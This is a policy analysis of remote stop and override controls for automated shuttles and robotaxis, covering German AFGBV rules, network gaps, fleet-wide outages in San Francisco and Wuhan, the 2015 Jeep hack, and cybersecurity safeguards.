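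The case against an immediate brake is strongest on a level crossing. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs almost 250 metres to stop. If somebody presses the button as the shuttle rolls onto the tracks, a brake wired to bypass the software stops the shuttle on the crossing. Software with an accurate map could drive the shuttle off the crossing before stopping it, but then the stop would again depend on the software. The safest precaution for a prototype is a test route without level crossings.

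Someone must be able to move a vehicle that has stopped in the wrong place. A safety driver can do this within seconds. Remote assistance works only if the automated driving system is still working, and remote driving needs a good connection. If none of these options is available, somebody has to travel to the vehicle. In San Francisco, Cruise's field staff reached the scene 10 to 15 minutes after the crash. That delay could be serious if the vehicle were in front of a fire station, and far worse if many vehicles stopped at once.

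An override can therefore be valuable even when it does not help avoid the original collision. A hand-held controller that works at walking pace is enough to move a stopped vehicle, provided somebody is there to use it. It does not have to take effect within a second or work at 30 km/h.

### What "at any time" means

The German requirement that people can deactivate the vehicle "at any time" is fairly easy to understand when the button is on board, but a button in a control room raises the question of whether a one-second gap in the mobile network breaks the law.

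For regular operation, § 8(1) no. 2 of the AFGBV requires a keeper applying for approval of an operating area to prove that both deactivation and the approval of manoeuvres are possible there at any time. Under § 10(1) no. 3, the authority must revoke the area's approval if this is no longer guaranteed.

Bitkom fears that authorities could treat temporary network failures as grounds for suspension or revocation. It argues that short interruptions, such as when a vehicle switches networks, are technically almost unavoidable and do not impair safe operation. It wants the AFGBV and the StVG to define the requirement as met if the system performs continuously and has suitable backups and fallbacks.

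Some clarification is sensible. "No longer guaranteed" fits a route with a permanent dead spot better than a brief gap, but a cautious official could apply it to both. Bitkom's wording is too loose, because it sets no maximum length for a gap. Requiring a minimum average availability would not solve this, because an average doesn't limit the length of any single gap. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for 3.6 seconds an hour. If that time is split into 36 equal gaps, the shuttle travels less than a metre in each without a working remote button, but if it comes as one gap, the shuttle travels 30 metres.

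A better definition of "at any time" would limit how long each gap in the connection can last. The control room could send a signal several times a second, and the vehicle would stop by itself if none arrived for, for example, half a second. "At any time" would then mean that either a person can stop the vehicle or it has already begun to stop. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels about 4 metres in half a second. A much shorter limit would make it stop suddenly more often, causing more falls like the one in Columbus.

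Bitkom did not ask for this change to the test rule in § 16(3) no. 5, which uses the same words. It has less need to, because the rule already requires somebody at the vehicle. A developer can give that person a button and treat a remote button as an extra, so the person can still deactivate the vehicle if the network fails.

The button on board must then work at all times, even when the main computer has crashed. On a closed track, an inspector can check this by switching off the computer and pressing the button.

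The legal question would be harder in a driverless test, because during a gap in the link there might be no person or device that could reliably stop the prototype. Bitkom's tolerance for short gaps would be defensible in such a test only if a separate device applied the brakes when the signal stopped.

### German duties after a stop

Before an approved vehicle in a minimal risk condition may drive on, § 14(3) of the AFGBV requires the Technical Supervision to investigate what triggered the condition and whether it was necessary, and to document the result. After a defect, somebody must then drive the vehicle manually. A vehicle without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only when the Technical Supervision initiates this.

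These duties would probably not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. They begin once the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, and the robotaxi's first stop was brief and came before it reached one. A German rule for collisions would have to apply from the moment of impact and keep the vehicle stationary until a person had checked around and underneath it.

Under an exception in § 14(3), if the stopped vehicle endangers the safety or flow of traffic, the keeper's staff must remove it from the road without delay, and the Technical Supervision may investigate afterwards using the stored driving data. This makes sense for a shuttle with a faulty sensor on a busy road, but after a collision it could encourage someone to move the vehicle before looking underneath. In German law, "without delay" ("unverzüglich") means without culpable delay, which leaves time to look, but the ordinance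 should require this check expressly.

Bitkom objects to the duty of removal for a different reason, arguing that a broken-down vehicle can often stand safely and legally at the roadside, like an ordinary car, and that removing it immediately takes unnecessary effort. This argument is reasonable for a properly parked vehicle, to which the duty arguably does not apply anyway, but less persuasive for one standing in a traffic lane.

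If the KBA waives § 14 for a test, the permit should replace the duties in that section with a simple procedure for who checks the vehicle after a stop, who may release it and who calls for help. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had alerted the emergency services, and a bystander made the call.

The rescuers also need a way to keep the vehicle still. The possible safety precautions listed in the AFGBV include technical measures that let emergency crews shut down the autonomous functions and prevent the vehicle from moving on its own. Bitkom nevertheless sees a lack of specific rules for how crews deal with the vehicle and the Technical Supervision, and suggests California's protocol as a model. In San Francisco, the crews had to use the car's communication system to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep it in place while they freed the pedestrian. A clearly marked switch on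 the outside of the vehicle would work without a network or remote staff.

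## Can the remote link be attacked or fail for many vehicles at once?

A control room can send commands to every vehicle it serves, so an intruder who gets into its computers can do the same. A power cut or software fault can also leave all those vehicles without remote help at once. By contrast, a switch on the outside of a shuttle stops only that shuttle, and someone has to be standing next to it to use it.

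An average failure rate does not show this difference. Suppose a company runs 100 shuttles around the clock, and a human override is unavailable 1% of the time. If each shuttle has its own safety driver, and the drivers' lapses are unrelated, about one shuttle has no override at any moment. If every override depends on the same server, all 100 shuttles lose it together for about 100 minutes a week.

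### What an intruder gains from each control

| Control | What an intruder could do | Vehicles within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or stop button on site | Steer or stop | One, and the intruder has to be there |
| Remote stop | Stop vehicles in bad places, or keep them from leaving | The whole fleet |
| Remote assistance | Approve or propose a bad manoeuvre, which the vehicle may refuse | The whole fleet |
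| Remote steering and acceleration | Drive a vehicle out of its lane or into something | The whole fleet, unless each vehicle accepts only one workstation |
| Software updates | Change how the vehicle drives, or disable it | The whole fleet |

A false steering command, whether from an intruder or a careless operator, is more dangerous than a false stop because it can send a shuttle into an oncoming car. A false stop is dangerous only if the shuttle halts in a bad place. This supports the German distinction between remote deactivation and remote override.

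But the distinction is weaker for a fleet than for one vehicle. A single shuttle stopped in a side street is a nuisance, but several hundred vehicles stopped at rush hour can close a city's main roads to ambulances. If engineers make vehicles stop whenever they lose the control room's signal, an attacker can stop them without a valid command by disrupting that signal.

### The Jeep that nobody had designed for remote driving

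In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a motorway in St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment, but they had not settled with him what they would do. They entered through the mobile connection of the car's entertainment system and disabled the accelerator. Later, at low speed and away from the motorway, they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. At that time they could turn the steering wheel only in reverse.

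Within days, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for a software update. It also blocked the remote access within the mobile network, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the update.

A ban on remote override would not have prevented the attack on the Jeep, because the Jeep had no remote driving function. The researchers got in through the entertainment system, which its designers had connected to the mobile network for other reasons, and from there reached the electronics that control the car.

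The case also shows that a person on site may not be able to stop the vehicle. Greenberg was in the driver's seat with his foot on the brake pedal, and the Jeep did not stop. An on-site override protects against an intruder only if the intruder cannot switch it off, but the German test rule does not require the controls to be independent of the vehicle's other electronics.

### The buses that their maker could stop

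Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

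The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus could, and its maker had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so the bus could not transmit their pictures.

AFP's *Chinese buses have major security flaw, says Oslo operator* (2025) reported that the flaw could let the manufacturer or others take control of the vehicle. Ruter's published findings are narrower, covering stopping and disabling the bus but not steering it. They describe what the access would allow and give no sign that Yutong had misused it.

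Yutong replied that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, the user interface and diagnostics but not vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. This does not fully answer Ruter, which was asking what somebody with Yutong's access could do, not whether Yutong would ask for approval. A bus would also stop if it lost power, even if nobody had interfered with its steering.

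Ruter found the problem fairly easy to contain because the bus's systems were only loosely connected to each other and had a single connection to the outside. The operator is building firewalls and a delay that lets it inspect updates before they reach the bus. It expects the task to become harder as manufacturers add driver assistance and automation. In an automated shuttle, the computer that receives data from outside may also steer the vehicle.

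The delay is acceptable for updates, which can wait until the next morning, but it would make an emergency stop command useless. A vehicle that needs both therefore has to receive them through different channels.

Remote deactivation therefore needs protection too, even though it is the less dangerous power. German law requires that approved autonomous vehicles can be deactivated remotely. A regulator who asks for a stop button in every control room is also asking developers to build the ability that worried Ruter.

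### San Francisco: too many questions at once

Fleets can stop without an attack. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone stops and then takes turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer.

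In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first five hours they had few problems. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and directed the cars to park or return to their depots.

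The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, and the figure may include ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reports 63 such retrievals.

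Even if only a small share of vehicles get stuck, they can do serious harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The surge in requests that stranded the cars had also slowed the hotline, which made the cars harder to report.

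It is less clear whether the mobile network also failed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G service went down and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, which better fits cars that waited in a queue and later drove on. The two problems may have occurred on different streets.

#### Why an average staffing ratio does not help

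The average workload for Waymo's remote assistants in San Francisco was probably small, even at a ratio of about one assistant on duty for every 43 vehicles. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer and the requests had arrived evenly over eleven hours, they would have kept only five or six assistants busy.

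The requests did not arrive evenly. Suppose 20 assistants are available for a city and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. If 45 arrive each minute, one eighth more than they can handle, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes almost four minutes to reach an assistant. Cars stuck at junctions also cause more congestion, which can lead to further requests.

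Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during early deployment. Asking a human is sensible for one car at one dark junction, but the precaution made hundreds of cars depend on one group of people.

Since then, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark regions as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. These changes address the cause well, though mainly for power cuts. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the automation researcher Missy Cummings calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophe, and Philip Koopman wants companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

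More remote assistants would not solve everything. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the third car in a row before the first, the third car still cannot move because the cars ahead are in its way. Someone has to look at the whole street and decide which car goes first.

### Wuhan and the standstills of 2026

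On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. They belonged to Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police called it a system failure. Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that the city had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, and that the doors of the stopped cars still opened but some passengers were afraid to get out in heavy traffic.

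The most specific explanation comes from the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), whose *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that made them stop where they were. Several following vehicles ran into stationary robotaxis on main roads. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours because neither the emergency button nor the screen telephone brought effective help.

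Baidu has not confirmed this. By early September it had not published the cause or the changes it had made, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). It restarted the service in August, in outlying districts with simpler traffic. If only about a tenth of the fleet stalled, either most cars were off the road at the time or the fault affected only some cars.

Chinese authorities nevertheless responded nationwide by halting new permits, which prevented companies from enlarging their fleets or starting new tests, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, requires automated vehicles to respond reasonably by themselves when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than simply leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网.

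Vehicles can also get stuck for reasons other than the remote link. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo vehicles got stuck in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 among crowds, traffic and closed roads after the fireworks, and that some ran out of battery. Even a perfect connection would not have cleared the roads. Waymo's roadside crew and tow trucks removed cars on site.

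The Wuhan case shows why it is hard to decide how soon a vehicle should stop after losing its signal. Stopping after half a second is safer when only one vehicle is affected, but if the fault is in the control room, the same rule stops the entire fleet in its lanes. Allowing a longer gap reduces this danger but leaves each vehicle unsupervised for longer.

A safety driver removes most of the conflict, because the driver can keep supervising the shuttle or drive it manually when it loses contact with the control room. Without a safety driver, the vehicle needs a fallback that can move it out of the traffic lane, which a prototype may lack. Stopping in the lane is probably acceptable for a test with only a few shuttles on a quiet route, but it would be hard to justify for 100 vehicles on a ring road.

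### Making the remote controls safer

#### Checking who sent the command

The vehicle should accept a command only if a cryptographic signature proves that the command came from an authorised workstation, has not been altered and is not a recording of an earlier one. This is standard technology, but it does not stop an intruder who has stolen an employee's login, or a malicious employee.

Limiting what each login can do reduces the damage an intruder can cause. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. A developer could similarly link each vehicle to one workstation at the start of a shift. A stolen login would then endanger one shuttle instead of ten, as long as the intruder could not change the links.

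Commands to the whole fleet should require a stricter check, such as approval by two people. An operator should be able to stop a single vehicle without a colleague's approval, because waiting would take longer than the three seconds available to avoid hitting the cyclist.

#### Letting the vehicle refuse

All seven American companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Ignoring such advice protects against intruders as well as careless staff, but only if the software detects the danger. A Waymo vehicle failed to detect it when it passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

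Letting the software refuse commands also conflicts with the purpose of an override. If the software predicts that the cyclist will stop, it may reject a command to steer behind her as an unnecessary swerve. A human cannot override a vehicle that can always reject steering commands, but if the vehicle had to accept every command, an intruder could steer it too.

A partial solution is to limit remote commands by fixed rules that do not depend on the software's view of the traffic. The vehicle could always accept braking, accept remote steering only at low speed, and reject sudden large steering movements. Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h) for remote driving restricts remote steering to low speed. However, it also rules out the remote steering that might save the cyclist at 30 km/h, so engineers cannot provide both full protection against intruders and a full emergency override.

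#### Separating the stop from the steering

A shuttle can have a separate receiver for remote stop commands, and this receiver can only apply the brakes. An intruder who takes it over can stop the shuttle but not drive it. If an intruder takes over the steering computer, the control room can still stop the shuttle through the separate receiver.

The two radio channels also have to stay separate behind the receivers, because if they end in the same computer, both fail when it crashes. Putting them on different mobile networks helps against congestion, but a power cut or a fault in the control room that sends the commands can still disable both.

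#### Giving priority to the person on site

If a safety driver and a remote operator steer in different directions, averaging their commands could take the shuttle straight into the obstacle that both wanted to avoid. One set of controls therefore has to override the other. It should be the local controls, because the safety driver sees the street directly and only somebody on site can interfere with them. Germany's remote driving ordinance requires the remote equipment to disconnect when a driver in the vehicle uses the controls. The German test rule was written for tests without remote steering and sets no order of priority.

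Stopping needs a different rule, under which the safety driver and the control room operator can each stop the shuttle and neither can cancel the other's stop alone. If the safety driver faints or a stranger seizes the joystick, the control room can still stop the shuttle, though it cannot steer it.

Local controls must also override remote commands during an attack. In the Jeep, the driver's brake pedal normally had priority, but the intruders disabled it. An inspector should therefore test the local brake and steering while a technician sends contradictory remote commands.

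#### Enough staff for the worst hour

The number of remote staff needed depends on their task. Emergency override requires one attentive person per vehicle, which is also the ratio in the German remote driving ordinance. For remote assistance, one person can serve many vehicles as long as few of them need help at once.

A regulator can use a drill to test how remote assistants handle many requests at once. If ten shuttles request help together and two assistants need 30 seconds for each answer, the last shuttle receives its answer after two and a half minutes. The developer must then add staff, shorten the answers or show that the shuttles can wait where they cause no harm. In California, a drill would also test whether the staffing method a company has described to the DMV works.

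### What UN Regulation 155 and the German review require

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, sets international cybersecurity requirements for vehicle approval. A manufacturer needs an approval for each vehicle type and a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must assess the risks to the vehicle, including those from suppliers and external servers, and must take proportionate measures and test them. It must also monitor attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authority at least once a year.

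The regulation's listed measures include a check that messages received by the vehicle are authentic and unaltered. The regulation requires the manufacturer to secure whatever functions the vehicle has, but it does not set rules on whether a control room may steer the vehicle or only stop it.

Germany adds its own review for autonomous vehicles. In the version of the AFGBV that the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr sent to the Bundesrat, a manufacturer applying for an operating permit must submit an IT security concept, and the KBA must involve the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in reviewing it. The KBA also checks, at least in samples, whether the documented measures are present in a vehicle supplied by the manufacturer. After approval, the BSI helps assess IT security during market surveillance, and changes to the vehicle need the KBA's approval before use.

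The ministry planned two additional posts at the BSI for this work. Two specialists may be enough to handle a few applications a year, but hardly enough to closely examine frequent software changes by many manufacturers.

This review is part of the operating permit, not the test permit. For a test, the KBA can waive the relevant sections, although the StVG separately requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to prove throughout development and operation that the vehicle and its connected systems are secure against attack. UN Regulation 155 leaves a similar gap, because a developer usually starts with an approved vehicle and that approval doesn't cover the computer and remote link added later. The KBA can close the gap by making a security review a condition of the test permit.

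California requires the safety case for a test to cover cybersecurity, which the state's DMV defines to include communications, supporting computer systems and remote assistance. This is a better starting point for tests, because a prototype is most likely to be weak in its added equipment.

### How much exposure would a ban on remote override remove?

Developers can reply that their vehicles have remote links anyway, because they use the mobile network to install updates, collect data and often provide remote assistance. The Jeep and the Yutong bus both had connections that worried security specialists, and neither had remote driving. On this view, banning remote override would remove only one of several ways to attack a vehicle.

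A ban on remote steering would do little to stop a skilled intruder who can alter the vehicle's software. An automated shuttle's software already controls the steering, so an intruder who can replace it does not need a remote steering function. Secure software updates matter far more against this kind of attack.

A ban on remote steering removes most of the danger from false steering commands when the cause is a stolen login, a dishonest employee or a command sent to the wrong vehicle. These cases involve functions that already exist, so nobody has to break into the vehicle's software. If the control room can only stop the vehicle or propose manoeuvres, the worst direct result is a badly placed stop or a bad manoeuvre that the vehicle fails to reject.

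The links also differ in when they have to be open. A developer can install updates in the depot, with an employee present, and block them while the shuttle is on the road. An emergency override has to be available throughout the drive, so it adds exposure when an attack would be most dangerous, even in a vehicle that already has a mobile connection.

The danger to a whole fleet is a weaker reason for the ban in tests, where a developer may have only a few vehicles on the road. It is a stronger reason in large commercial services, but Germany already allows their supervisors to work remotely, where they can command a vehicle to stop but cannot steer it. Remote override adds a modest risk to a trial of one or two low-speed shuttles, each linked to one workstation. Letting the shuttles accept software updates while driving is a larger risk, and it remains even if the developer gives up remote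 override.
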